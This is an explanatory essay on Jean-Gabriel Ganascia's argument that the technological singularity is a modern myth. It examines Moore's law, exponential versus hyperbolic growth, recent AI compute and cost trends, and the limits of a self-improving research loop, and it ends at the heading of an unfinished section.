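# Jean-Gabriel Ganascia's critique of the technological singularity as a modern myth

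## What is the technological singularity, and what does Ganascia say against it?

The technological singularity is a supposed moment when machines surpass human intelligence and people can no longer predict or control the course of history. The idea developed among mathematicians and science-fiction writers between the 1950s and the 1990s, and the American inventor Ray Kurzweil later popularized it. Some believers expect to merge with machines and put off death for as long as they like, while others fear that machines will displace humanity.

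In *Le mythe de la singularité* (2017), the French computer scientist and philosopher Jean-Gabriel Ganascia argued that nobody has good scientific grounds for expecting the singularity. He sees it as a story about the end of the world, much older than computers, told in the vocabulary of computing. He has spent his career in AI research and thinks well of what the field has achieved, so he objects to a forecast about AI rather than to the technology. That forecast has changed considerably as people have repeated it, and some of his objections are stronger against one version than another.

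### How the idea took shape

The word "singularity" first appears in this context in *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, an obituary by von Neumann's friend, the mathematician Ulam (1958). Ulam recalled a conversation between them about the ever faster progress of technology, which seemed to be leading to "some essential singularity" in human history, after which life could not go on in its familiar form. In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function stops behaving regularly. The function 1/x has one at zero, where it has no value, and it grows past every finite limit as x shrinks towards zero. Ulam gave the conversation a single sentence, which doesn't mention thinking machines and leaves open which of the two men chose the word. Kurzweil (2005), in *The Singularity Is Near*, repeated the sentence in quotation marks as von Neumann's own.

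The British statistician I. J. Good supplied those in 1965. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any person, however clever. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design a better one, and Good called the runaway that would follow an "intelligence explosion". The first ultraintelligent machine would then be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. (Kurzweil prints the passage at the head of a section and stops just before the proviso.)

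Vernor Vinge, a mathematician who also wrote science fiction, joined the word to the machine. At a symposium that NASA sponsored, Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, predicted that technology would produce greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years and that the human era would end shortly after. He noticed that von Neumann seemed to have had only ordinary progress in mind. For Vinge superhuman intelligence was the essence of the matter, and without it the world would merely get more technical riches than it could absorb. He listed four routes:

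- computers that are "awake" and superhumanly intelligent;
- large networks that wake up together with their users;
- links between people and computers so close that the user counts as superhuman;
- biological improvement of the human brain.

He wrote that the first three depend largely on better hardware, and he based his confidence largely on how steadily hardware had improved over the preceding decades. He also described how the singularity might never happen. If single neurons compute far more than most researchers assumed, the machines of 1992 could be as much as ten orders of magnitude (ten billion times) short of a brain, and hardware progress might level off before closing the gap. Both believers in the singularity and their critics sometimes overlook this passage.

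Kurzweil made the idea broader and vaguer. His singularity is "a future period" in which technology changes so fast and so deeply that it transforms human life irreversibly. He expects exponential growth, which is growth by a constant factor in each equal period, to cause this. He illustrates it with lily pads that double in number every few days. When they cover slightly less than one per cent of a lake, the owner thinks he can safely go on holiday, but seven doublings later (a 128-fold increase) they cover all of it. A quantity that doubles every T years will be 2^(t/T) times its starting size after t years. It soon becomes enormous, but it is finite at every date, unlike 1/x at zero.

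Kurzweil acknowledges that the growth rates stay finite, and he writes that the rupture exists only from the standpoint of people who have not enhanced themselves. Nearly two decades later, in *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), he repeated that he uses the word as a metaphor for our inability to comprehend such a shift, and he kept his date of about 2045. So it would be unfair to accuse him of confusing an exponential curve with a mathematical singularity. But he still needs a further reason to think that finite growth will exceed people's understanding at roughly that time.

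Two more recent terms have largely replaced Good's "ultraintelligent machine". Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do the full range of intellectual tasks that people can do. Superintelligence is AI that greatly exceeds the best human performance in nearly every intellectual field. Vinge had already seen that the second idea is ambiguous. It could mean a mind like ours running a million times faster, which would be superhuman in a weak sense, or it could mean a better kind of mind. Speed alone might never produce the better kind. Vinge doubted, for example, that a thousand years of a dog's thinking would add up to one human insight.

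### Three forecasts under one name

Writers on the singularity often run together three claims that do not depend on one another.

The oldest claim, made in Ulam's obituary, is that technological change as a whole is accelerating. Kurzweil supports it with charts of key events, from the origin of life to the personal computer, that show shrinking intervals between them. He believes that the rate of progress doubles every decade, and calculates that the twenty-first century will therefore bring about twenty thousand years of progress at the pace of 2000. This claim depends on trend lines and could be true even if no machine ever designed another.

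Good's claim is about a feedback loop in which a machine improves machines, and it does not require a smooth trend beforehand. Some of the people who take it most seriously have little interest in trends. The Singularity Institute, a research group later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, expected an intelligence explosion but did not claim to know when it would happen. It suspected that AI was "primarily a software problem" that would need new insight and that faster chips would not solve. Because the group never based its position on hardware trends, refuting it requires addressing self-improvement.

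Another idea is mind uploading, the hope that a person could be copied onto a computer and go on living there. It belongs to transhumanism, the movement that wants to use technology to overcome human biological limits, including death. Uploading requires a view about what a person is. Kurzweil calls himself a "patternist" and points out that the particles in his body change within weeks while the pattern they make continues. If a person is a pattern, another medium might carry it. Someone could accept everything Good wrote and reject the idea of uploading, or the reverse.

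Kurzweil's books combine all three. The first has a section on uploading the brain, and in the second he predicts that people will extend their brains with "virtual neurons in the cloud". A LessWrong essay, *Review of Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, criticizes his definition as looser than that of earlier users of the term, who meant the arrival of machine superintelligence. Vinge did mean this, but the term hardly had that meaning in the conversation Ulam reported.

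Ganascia also addresses the whole package. Seuil, his publisher, announced the book with questions about machines that become more powerful than we are, about a "cybersociety" with humanity at its margins, and about immortality by downloading our minds. He has also argued separately against the third forecast, or at least against the practical project closest to it, Elon Musk's plan for brain implants that would add to human memory. Asked about this plan in La Réserve Magazine's *Is our human authenticity under threat from artificial intelligence?*, Ganascia replied that memory is much more than stored information, that it is spread through the brain and comes in several kinds, and that we still understand too little about the brain for such a plan. Even if it worked, he would want to avoid it no matter what, because whoever controlled the device could write into a person's mind or erase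 it.

### Ganascia and his book

Ganascia, born in 1955, studied both engineering and philosophy, and has said that using machines to analyse thought let him combine the two. His military service pushed him the same way. He told La Réserve Magazine that he served in a unit that studied night-time surveillance images, and wondered whether a machine could spare people whole nights in front of a screen. He published *L'Âme machine* ("the machine soul") with Seuil in 1990. When *Le mythe de la singularité* appeared, he was a professor at Pierre and Marie Curie University in Paris, based at its computer science laboratory, LIP6, and chaired the ethics committee of the CNRS, France's national centre for scientific research. EUNIS's *Jean-Gabriel Ganascia* (2018), a speaker's biography for a conference on university computing, credits him with more than 400 publications and lists machine learning,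 the ethics of autonomous agents and the digital humanities among his subjects. It also lists a second book on AI from 2017, whose title is a question about whether AI is heading towards a "programmed domination".

*Le mythe de la singularité* is a 135-page book in Seuil's series Science ouverte ("open science"). Its subtitle asks whether we should fear artificial intelligence, and well-known people had been answering yes. The publisher's summary names the physicist Stephen Hawking and Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates among the scientists and entrepreneurs who shared the outlook and worried about it. It calls Kurzweil and the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom "technogurus". *Les promesses de la singularité technologique*, an essay by the psychologists Leroux and Larivée (2025) that starts from Ganascia's book, opens with the alarms of Hawking and Musk and credits Ganascia for this framing.

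According to their essay, Ganascia names the forecasters Kurzweil, Bostrom, the roboticist Hans Moravec, Hugo de Garis, Kevin Warwick, Bill Joy and David Pearce, each with his own scenario. He describes two routes to the singularity, through an AI that learns indefinitely without human help or through an AI that builds ever more powerful AIs. He also discusses the Human Brain Project, the European attempt to simulate a brain on a supercomputer, and the protest by more than a hundred researchers against its management, aims and cost.

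Four claims carry the argument.

1. Moore's law cannot support the forecast. Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles at a regular interval, about every two years. Ganascia denies that a record of past doublings, however long, can tell anyone that machines will overtake people, let alone when.
2. Computing is not autonomy. A machine has technical autonomy if it carries out a task without a person directing each step. Philosophical autonomy is the capacity to give oneself one's own laws and ends. Ganascia grants machines the first and denies them the second, and he does not think that more computing power leads from one to the other.
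3. The story is eschatology in scientific language. An eschatology is a doctrine about the end of the world or the final destiny of humanity. Seuil's summary speaks of a "new millenarianism", and the neuroscientist Yehezkel Ben-Ari, in *The pseudo-scientific vision of the evolution reviewed by the preachers* (2017), found the book's parallel with the monotheistic religions and their better world to come "striking".
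4. Its promoters gain from it. Leroux and Larivée credit Ganascia with the image of the *pompier pyromane*, the firefighter who starts fires: some of those who sound the alarm about AI are also paying for its development.

The first of these claims is epistemological, meaning that it concerns what would justify a belief. Ganascia asks what evidence would entitle anyone to announce the singularity and finds that the forecasters do not have it. He does not need to show that the event is impossible, which would be harder. Similarly, if someone predicted a great earthquake for 2045 because small tremors had been growing more frequent, a critic could show that the tremors give no such date without proving that no earthquake will happen. The third and fourth claims help to explain why people might believe the singularity forecast without that evidence. The second claim is different because it is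 about machines themselves, and much depends on it.

### The argument in his own words

Ganascia restated his position in a three-page article for the 2018 *Artificial Intelligence* issue of The UNESCO Courier. He starts by separating two meanings of "AI". In the proper sense, it is a scientific discipline that officially began at a summer workshop at Dartmouth College in 1956, and its aim is to simulate the faculties of intelligence on machines. The discipline is based on the conjecture that one could describe every cognitive function, from perception to scientific discovery, precisely enough to program a computer to reproduce it. He writes that nothing in more than sixty years has disproved the conjecture or proved it beyond doubt.

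The other meaning is an artificial being that possesses intelligence and competes with us. Ganascia traces this idea to legends like that of the golem, a clay figure in Jewish folklore that comes to life. He names Hawking, Musk, Kurzweil and the proponents of AGI as having revived it. He declines to discuss AGI because "at least for now" it owes more to science fiction than to experiment and observation. He wrote this four years before the release of ChatGPT, and the qualification shows that he was judging the evidence of the day.

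Ganascia also uses the history of the field to argue for caution about dates. In 1958 the economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that a machine would be world chess champion within ten years. In 1965 a ten-year-old child beat a computer at chess. A program did defeat the reigning champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, almost three decades later than Simon had predicted. Kurzweil draws the opposite lesson from that match. He argues that Kasparov scorned computer chess in 1992 and lost five years later because computer power had kept doubling.

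According to the article's introduction, Ganascia answers "no" to the question of whether machines are likely to become smarter than humans. Yet in the text that follows, he writes that machines already exceed our cognitive faculties in most fields, and that most dimensions of intelligence, "except perhaps humour", can be analysed and reconstructed by computer. He accepts that machines can outperform people but denies that this gives them a will. He describes their autonomy as "purely technological", a chain of material causes from the intake of information to a decision, and says they remain bound to the objectives people have given them. He therefore concludes that they pose "no existential threat to humanity".

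The epistemological objection alone cannot establish that conclusion, because showing that a forecast lacks support only leaves the danger unproven. For there to be no danger, Ganascia must be right about autonomy, and it must also be true that a machine without a will of its own cannot pose a threat on that scale.

### What he does fear

In The UNESCO Courier, Ganascia sorts worries about AI into three groups: the loss of work, the loss of personal autonomy and freedom, and the replacement of humanity. He dismisses only the last outright. He thinks work is changing and requiring new skills rather than disappearing, and that freedom is safe as long as people stay vigilant about technological intrusion into private life.

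Ganascia is more specific in the interview with La Réserve Magazine, where he puts a political danger first. Democratic states have territories and strict rules, but the digital world gives unlimited space and power to forces that do not have to account for their actions. A machine can pick out one face among millions with 99 per cent accuracy, and a government could mount such devices on traffic lights and fine everyone who jaywalks. That might well reduce accidents. Ganascia argues that nobody should decide on it lightly, because a society can turn into a "living nightmare" through measures that each have some merit. He also wonders whether people will keep their freedom to decide once they rely on systems that are better informed and more experienced than they are.

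In each of these cases, people cause or allow the harm, and they could do otherwise. This is where Ganascia differs most from Vinge, who thought that the singularity will happen if it can. Vinge argued that the advantages of automation are so great that a country which outlawed the decisive machine would only ensure that someone else built it first. Ganascia rejects this determinism. He says humanity will always keep its power over its decisions and over the kind of society it wants. He states this as a conviction, and in the interview he does not answer Vinge's point about competition.

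## Can Moore's law predict machines more capable than people?

Forecasts of the singularity often start from a short magazine article that Gordon Moore published in 1965, when he ran research at Fairchild Semiconductor. Moore looked at how many components a manufacturer should put on a chip to make each component as cheap as possible. That number had roughly doubled every year since 1959. He had only a handful of data points, but he expected the doubling to continue for at least ten years, which would take the industry from about 60 components per chip to about 65,000. In 1975 he predicted that the pace would slow to a doubling every two years by the end of the decade, because part of the earlier growth had come from designers wasting less of the chip's surface, and little waste remained.

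Later writers have confused the two versions. Leroux and Larivée date a doubling time of 18 months to 1965, while Edge's *Moore's Law*, an essay in favour of retiring the idea, attributes a doubling time of two years to the 1965 article. Repeated doubling magnifies the difference. Over 20 years, doubling every two years gives a factor of 2^10 = 1,024, doubling every 18 months gives about 10,000, and doubling every year, Moore's original rate, gives about a million.

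Kurzweil turned this record of one industry into a general rule, the law of accelerating returns. He counted the calculations per second that $1,000 would buy, rather than transistors, so he could extend the curve back to the calculating machines of about 1900. His chart runs from electromechanical machines through relays, vacuum tubes and single transistors to integrated circuits, and Moore's law covers only the last of these. He drew similar curves for memory, internet traffic and DNA sequencing. He explained the acceleration by arguing that each generation of tools helps people build the next one faster. He also thought that the rate of doubling was rising. In a 2001 essay named after the law, he reported that computing per dollar took three years to double before 1950, two years between 1950 and 1966, and about one year by the time he wrote.

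Kurzweil estimated that a machine would need about 10^16 calculations per second to do what a brain does, and he expected $1,000 to buy that much computing power by the early 2020s.

### A regularity is not a law of nature

Ganascia's own objection is that past doublings cannot justify the forecast, and it would hold even if every future chip arrived on schedule. Unlike a law of nature, which holds whatever people want, Moore's law held because companies spent heavily to keep transistor counts doubling. The companies also used it as a timetable. The French technology writer Olivier Ezratty pointed out on his blog, Opinions Libres, that an industry may settle for the scheduled pace when it could go faster, and may stop mentioning the law when it falls behind.

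Ezratty checked several of these curves and found that they stall and jump. The cost of DNA sequencing plunged from about 2006, when laboratories abandoned the older Sanger method, and then almost stopped falling, according to Opinions Libres. In Opinions Libres' *Les avancées de l'intelligence artificielle* (2016), he also compared two fairly expensive Asus laptops, one from 2006 and one from 2016. Doubling every two years would have improved each specification 32-fold, but none improved that much: the processor was 3.7 times faster, the graphics 12 times and the Wi-Fi 24 times, and the battery had hardly changed. The iPhone's processor did keep pace, improving 18-fold in eight years against an expected 16-fold, and one can usually find a smooth exponential by choosing which specification to plot.

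Theodore Modis, who studies growth curves, objected to Kurzweil on more general grounds, arguing that every natural process that looks exponential eventually turns out to follow an S-curve. The usual equation for an S-curve is dx/dt = rx(1 − x/M), where M is the ceiling on x. While x is far below M, the term in brackets is close to 1 and the curve almost matches an exponential. By the time x reaches a tenth of M, it is about ten per cent below its initial exponential. An observer might only then notice the bend, and from that point x can grow at most tenfold. Modis therefore estimated that about one order of magnitude of growth remains after Kurzweil's "knee", the point where the curve seems to turn upwards.

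Kurzweil accepts that each technology follows an S-curve, but replies that a new technology takes over when the old one's curve flattens, as transistors took over from vacuum tubes. That describes the last century of computing fairly well. But the four past replacements do not guarantee another, and Ganascia's objection applies to the chain of curves as much as to any single curve.

Leroux and Larivée add that transistors cannot shrink forever. They also warn that the people who report on the state of Moore's law have something to sell. In 2022 Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, presented new graphics chips and announced that the law was dead. A few days later, the head of Intel presented new processors and said that it was alive.

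Predictions of when Moore's law would end have not done well either. The Edge essay and Ezratty both put the limit at around 5 nanometres. Manufacturers have since sold chips labelled 5 and 3 nanometres, although these labels no longer correspond to the size of any part of a transistor. More importantly, shrinking transistors is only one way to get more computing power. In 2016 Ezratty listed several others, including stacked layers, new materials and specialized processors, and noted that graphics chips were already running neural networks. The AI boom later relied on such specialized chips, so the physical limit turned out to be a weak reason to expect AI to stall.

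### Does more computing make a machine more intelligent?

Leroux and Larivée argue that even if computing keeps growing exponentially, machines will only process data more efficiently, without becoming more intelligent. They believe that added complexity creates no new properties and that AI does what it has always done, only faster and more reliably.

Ganascia denies that computing power gives a machine a will, but he accepts that it makes machines more capable. In The UNESCO Courier, he writes that the growing power of machines since 2010 has made it possible to apply deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks, to enormous quantities of data. He calls the result a renaissance of AI.

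The evidence favours him over Leroux and Larivée on this point. According to *Trends in AI*, a set of statistics from Epoch AI, a research group that follows the field, training with more computing, power and data has consistently led to better performance. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* calls the growth of computing the key to AI progress. Networks of the same kind, trained at greater scale, perform tasks that smaller ones failed at. One can refuse to call that intelligence, but then the objection no longer applies to a forecast about what machines will be able to do.

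A narrower version of the objection still holds. A transistor count doesn't measure ability, and there is no established way to calculate how much computing a given skill requires. Kurzweil knew that hardware was only part of the problem, but his hardware curve couldn't predict which approach to software would work. He expected the software to come from scanning and modelling the brain, and allowed until 2029 for a machine to match human intelligence. Useful software came mostly from training neural networks on text instead, which needed far more computing than earlier methods but no detailed model of the brain.

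### Predicting a break from an unbroken line

Leroux and Larivée also accuse believers in the singularity of contradicting themselves by assuming that Moore's law will continue without a break and then using it to predict a sudden break in history. Leroux and Larivée do not credit Ganascia with this objection, but they say that all three parts of their essay refer to his book, so the idea may still be his.

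The charge of contradiction fails because a continuous process can cause an abrupt change if there is a threshold. Water in a kettle warms steadily and then boils, and anyone who knows the boiling point can predict the boil from the steady warming. But people learned the boiling point by boiling water, and nobody has watched a civilization pass through a singularity. The forecaster has to get the threshold from somewhere other than the trend. Kurzweil proposes 10^16 calculations per second, but this figure is much less certain than the curve he compares it with.

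The objection is stronger against Kurzweil's claims about the time after the singularity. He wrote that the machine intelligence created in 2045 would be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence in 2005. If the singularity ends our ability to foresee events, a trend from before it is a poor guide to what happens afterward. The criticism applies less to Vinge because he predicted much less about that period.

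### Why an exponential contains no singularity

The mathematics depends on how strongly a quantity feeds its own growth. Let x be some measure of technology, x0 its starting value and k a constant. If growth is proportional to x, then

dx/dt = kx, which gives x(t) = x0·e^(kt).

This is exponential growth, which stays finite at every date however large k is. If growth is instead proportional to the square of x, then

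dx/dt = kx², which gives x(t) = x0/(1 − k·x0·t).

The denominator reaches zero at t = 1/(k·x0), so x becomes infinite at a definite date. This is a singularity in the mathematical sense. With x0 = 1 and k = 0.1 per year, the two curves are as follows.

| Years | Growth proportional to x | Growth proportional to x² |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.22 | 1.25 |
| 5 | 1.65 | 2 |
| 9 | 2.46 | 10 |
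| 9.9 | 2.69 | 100 |
| 10 | 2.72 | no finite value |

The exponential curve doubles every 6.9 years forever. The curve whose growth is proportional to x^2 takes five years to double, then two and a half, then one and a quarter. The sum of these intervals approaches ten years, when the curve reaches infinity. If growth is proportional to x^p, x becomes infinite at a finite date for any p above 1. With p = 1.1 and the same starting values, this takes 100 years. If p is below 1, growth is slower than exponential.

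Moore's law in its usual form is an exponential, so it has no singularity, however far the curve is extended, and no date on it is special. It is also hard to tell from early data which equation applies, because the two columns in the table differ by less than three per cent after two years.

In a famous case from 1960, the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a curve very close to the second equation to estimates of world population spanning about two thousand years. They calculated that the population would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026. The day passed with a little over eight billion people alive. Birth rates had begun to fall within a few decades of the paper, and the feedback that the equation assumed had weakened. No physical quantity can become infinite, so an equation that gives such a result must fail before the date it predicts.

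A defender of the singularity has two good replies. Kurzweil uses "singularity" as a metaphor, so his argument only needs a finite curve to cross a threshold. Exponential growth also makes his prediction less sensitive to errors about where the threshold is. If he has underestimated the brain's computing power a thousandfold, ten more doublings will make up the difference, which takes 20 years at a doubling every two years. This works only if the doublings continue and the threshold is one of computing power, and Ganascia questions both assumptions.

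The other reply is to give up the trend line and argue that AI can speed up its own improvement. If AI does more of the research that improves AI, its rate of growth may rise more than proportionally with its capability. Cotra (2026) makes this argument in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. She writes that a "naive extrapolation" leads to superintelligence within a year if acceleration compounds, but also that each new improvement takes more work to find than the last. The dispute is then about machines that improve machines, as it was for Good, and Moore's law has no special role in it.

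### What happened to computing after 2017

Ganascia's book appeared just as the growth of computing for AI was separating from the growth of the chip. The relevant quantity is training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model. Epoch AI estimates that it rose about 4.2-fold a year for the largest models from 2018 on, and breaks this down into three factors:

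- developers used 1.7 times as many chips each year;
- they trained for 1.5 times as long;
- each chip became 1.4 times as fast.

The three multiply to slightly less than 4.2 because Epoch AI lacked some figures for some models. With 2017 as the starting year, chip speed grows 1.6-fold and the other results barely change.

A 1.4-fold gain each year is a doubling every two years, the pace of Moore's law. Over eight years, that pace would have made training runs about 16 times larger, while growth of 4.2-fold a year makes them roughly 90,000 times larger. Someone who relied on Moore's law in 2017 would have been about right about chips but would have missed most of the growth in training runs.

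The rest came mainly from higher spending. Epoch AI's November 2026 figures show training compute growing fivefold a year since 2020, a total factor of about 10,000. Training costs are rising 3.5-fold a year, and since 2023 each dollar spent on AI chips has bought 49 per cent more performance each year. Multiplied together, these rates give 5.2-fold annual growth, close to the observed fivefold, and spending accounts for about three quarters of it on a logarithmic scale. This split is rough because the periods do not match exactly. Epoch AI also attributes most of the growth since 2010 to spending.

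*The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) estimates a slower but still steep rise in cost, of 2.4-fold a year since 2016 for the most compute-intensive models, with a plausible range of 2.0 to 3.1. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Anthropic spent $433 million on computing in 2023 and was spending at a rate of close to $40 billion a year by the third quarter of 2026.

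These figures also count against the strictest reading of Kurzweil's law. He thought that the doubling time for computing per dollar had already shrunk to about a year by 2001 and would keep shrinking. Epoch AI's figure of 49 per cent a year means a doubling every 1.7 years. The data cover only three years, and shifts in spending between generations of chips make them volatile, but they show no sign that the growth rate is rising.

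None of these numbers include the gains from better algorithms, which get more out of the same amount of computing. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* describes the gain as reaching the same capability with less computation. In 2016 Ezratty complained that nobody measured this, although a good part of digital progress came from it. An estimate in Epoch AI's *Machine Learning Trends* has since put the gain for language models at the equivalent of doubling the available computing every 5 to 14 months, or multiplying it by between 1.8 and 5.3 a year. Even the low end of that range is faster than the yearly improvement in chip speed.

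### Cheaper answers and better predictions

Two newer measurements reflect what machines can do more directly than transistor counts do. The first is the price of a given level of performance. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) calculated the lowest cost of reaching fixed scores on five benchmarks covering mathematics, science and games of skill. The cost fell about 47 per cent a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 model could score 75 per cent on a set of PhD-level science questions for about $0.30 a question. Less than 18 months later, another OpenAI model matched that score for $0.0004 a question.

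Rates varied widely around this average. Prices fell 16- to 19-fold a year for mathematics and 7- to 10-fold for game-based puzzles. They fell fastest, at 75-fold a year, when a score was first reached, and only 4.7-fold a year two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can briefly charge a premium for a new ability before competitors catch up. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier estimates ranging from about 3-fold to 1,000-fold a year, depending on the test and the level of performance. Nils H. Lehr, a reader of Roodman and Bye's article, raised the further problem that AI companies run at a loss, so investors may be funding part of the fall in prices.

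Moore's law shows how quickly an existing ability gets cheaper, not how soon a machine will do something that no machine could do before. Cheaper computing makes it easier to run a thousand copies of a model, but those copies might all fail at the same problem.

The second measurement is pretraining loss, which is more directly related to what the best models can do. In pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, in a huge body of text. The loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. A perfect predictor would score 0, and one that always gave the right token a probability of one half would score 0.69. Raising e to the power of the loss gives the perplexity. A loss of 0.69 gives a perplexity of 2, as if the model were always choosing between two equally likely tokens. Pachocki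 (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that modern AI mostly harnesses the intelligence that comes from training such predictors. He also published the company's own record of the measure.

Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), three researchers at METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, examined that record in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. They covered 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code, and reported that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, read the data as evidence that pretraining had not plateaued. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, then released the equivalent curve for Anthropic, which also falls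 over time.

People still disagree about how much the bend means. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that the sample of code is small and that OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens partway through. He reports the philosopher Toby Ord's worry that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement, but doubts this himself. A LessWrong user, gw (2026), offers a more ordinary explanation in *gw's Shortform*: OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and then the delayed improvements arrived together. If so, the steep part of the curve is partly catching up, and it would be unwise to expect it to last.

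The flat part is just as easy to misread. Mowshowitz points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, differ little in loss, although the later model is much more capable. The progress between them came from training after pretraining, especially reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful answers. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index.

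Direct measures of capability also show faster progress, with exceptions. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks, has risen by 14 points a year at the frontier since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning training. Epoch AI found an acceleration on three of four measures. The fourth was a test that allows only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and a single straight line best fitted its results over the whole period.

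### Do the new trends rescue the forecast?

Trends in loss and price per score are better evidence for a forecaster than Moore's law because they measure something about AI rather than the number of transistors on a chip. They also have known causes, such as larger training runs and better methods, so a forecaster can ask whether each cause is likely to continue. On that basis it is reasonable to extrapolate a year or two ahead, and companies plan their spending around such extrapolations.

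The new curves have the same defect as the old one as a way to predict when machines will surpass people. If a further fall of 0.3 in OpenAI's loss were enough to bring a decisive change, that change would take almost 14 years at the pace of 2022 to 2025, but less than two at the pace since February 2026. A forecaster using the same method would have given very different dates at the beginning and end of one year. The figure of 0.3 is also invented, because nobody knows the loss at which such a change would occur. Mowshowitz quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, as saying that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss.

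Ganascia is therefore right that Moore's law does not prove that machines will surpass people, and his point also applies to its successors when people use them in the same way. But it does not follow that progress will stop. That claim needs its own evidence. A critic who drew that conclusion in 2017 would have expected AI to slow down as chip progress did, and would have been badly wrong. Forecasters who expected rapid progress did better, even though Moore's law, which they cited, accounts for only a small part of the progress that followed.

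The best evidence for a future slowdown is the rising cost of training. If a training run costs $1 billion and the cost keeps rising 3.5-fold a year, a run five years later will cost about $525 billion, and a run ten years later will cost more than the world's entire annual output. Spending can't keep growing at this rate. Training runs can't keep getting longer either, because at some point a developer would do better to wait and start with better chips and methods. Epoch AI estimates that longer runs have provided about a third of the growth in compute since 2018 and that the end of this trend could slow growth after 2027. Developers could compensate by using more chips or by spreading a run across several data centres, and Epoch AI thinks that the main trends can continue until 2030. Better algorithms might also keep capabilities rising on a fixed budget.

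## Can machines produce new knowledge and improve themselves?

People have so far done most of the research that produces better algorithms. Good's intelligence explosion would begin when machines do this research better than people.

### Good's argument, step by step

1. People design a machine that is better than they are at designing machines.
2. People were good enough to design this machine, so a better designer should be able to design something better. The machine does so.
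3. Its successor is a better designer too, so the same reasoning applies to the successor, and to every machine after it.

None of these steps involves Moore's law. If chips stopped improving, the machines could still look for better training methods on existing chips. Transistor counts could also keep doubling for another century without starting a loop of self-improvement, as long as people did all the designing.

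The three steps give a reason to expect repeated improvement, but not an explosion. Suppose the first round adds ten points on some scale of ability, and each later round adds half as much as the one before. The total gain never reaches 20 points. If each round instead adds ten points and takes a year, progress is steady. An explosion requires gains that keep growing or rounds that keep getting shorter, and the three steps don't establish whether either will happen.

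Good's argument doesn't require machines that can solve every puzzle, though some critics think it does. Leroux and Larivée object that science after the singularity would have one final paradigm, in which robots make discoveries forever and solve every puzzle. This conflicts with the philosopher Thomas Kuhn's account, in which unsolved puzzles accumulate until scientists replace their framework. But a machine can design machines better than people do and still meet puzzles it can't solve. Good's argument is consistent with the machine changing its framework when that happens.

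### Where the loop could stall

Researchers tend to find the easiest improvements first. If each improvement takes twice as much work as the last, a machine that can do twice as much research after each one only keeps improving at the same pace.

Experiments also take time. Testing a new training method requires training a model with it, and a researcher who thinks a hundred times faster still has to wait for the run to finish. These runs compete for the same chips. In *AI is already massively speeding up AI research*, the blogger Linch (2026) points out that help from AI does not directly give a company more chips or data. Linch compares this to Los Alamos, arguing that twice as much brainpower there would not have produced the atomic bomb in half the time.

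Some tasks may resist automation altogether. If AI does a share f of the work s times as fast, and people do the rest at their old speed, the whole job goes

1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

times as fast. Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law. With f at 90 per cent and s at 10, the job goes 5.3 times as fast. Even if AI did its share instantly, the remaining tenth would limit the speed-up to tenfold. OpenAI wrote in *Research acceleration* (2026), a report from September, that it expects something similar in its own laboratory, where the tasks that are hardest to automate will take up more of the researchers' effort and become the bottlenecks.

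Believers in the loop can also use the formula in reply. If the automated share rises from 90 to 99 per cent, the limit rises from 10 to 100, and if machines do everything, this limit disappears. A small error about the last few per cent therefore causes a large error in the forecast speed.

### Does a machine only process what people already know?

The loop can't start if machines can't discover anything new, and Leroux and Larivée believe they can't. They write that a machine generates no knowledge and only processes information that people already have. When a program detects cancer in an X-ray, it applies medical knowledge that people have transferred to it. They cite Ganascia's 2017 book for the general claim but give no quotation or page number, and their paraphrase may be less cautious than his own wording.

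It is hard to reconcile with what he has written and said elsewhere. In The UNESCO Courier, he counted scientific discovery among the mental functions that AI is meant to reproduce. In October 2024, he defended the idea of creative machines in Visionary Marketing's interview *AGI (General Artificial Intelligence), Myth or Reality?* He recalled Alan Turing's 1950 reply to the objection that a machine cannot create. In Ganascia's account, Turing replied that creating means producing something that surprises us, and that he could easily write a program of a few lines whose behaviour nobody could anticipate. Ganascia agreed that machines can be made to create in this sense, but added that a fake Van Gogh made with AI isn't necessarily interesting.

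Surprise is weak evidence that a machine has produced new knowledge, since a pair of dice can surprise us too. Turing's explanation of why people think machines cannot surprise us is more useful. In a passage that the interview reprints, he blamed the false assumption, to which philosophers and mathematicians are especially prone, that a mind that knows a fact immediately knows all its consequences. Every theorem follows from its axioms, so in one sense a proof only processes known information, but the person who finds it still tells us something that nobody knew.

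The cancer example is also weaker than it looks. A program trained on images labelled by radiologists learns from their judgement, but one trained on labels from later biopsies may pick up signs that no radiologist has noticed. Leroux and Larivée themselves mention a counterexample, the successors of the Go program AlphaGo, which play chess and shogi without having received instructions. Those programs improved by playing against themselves, so nobody transferred strategies to them.

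### What machines have proved

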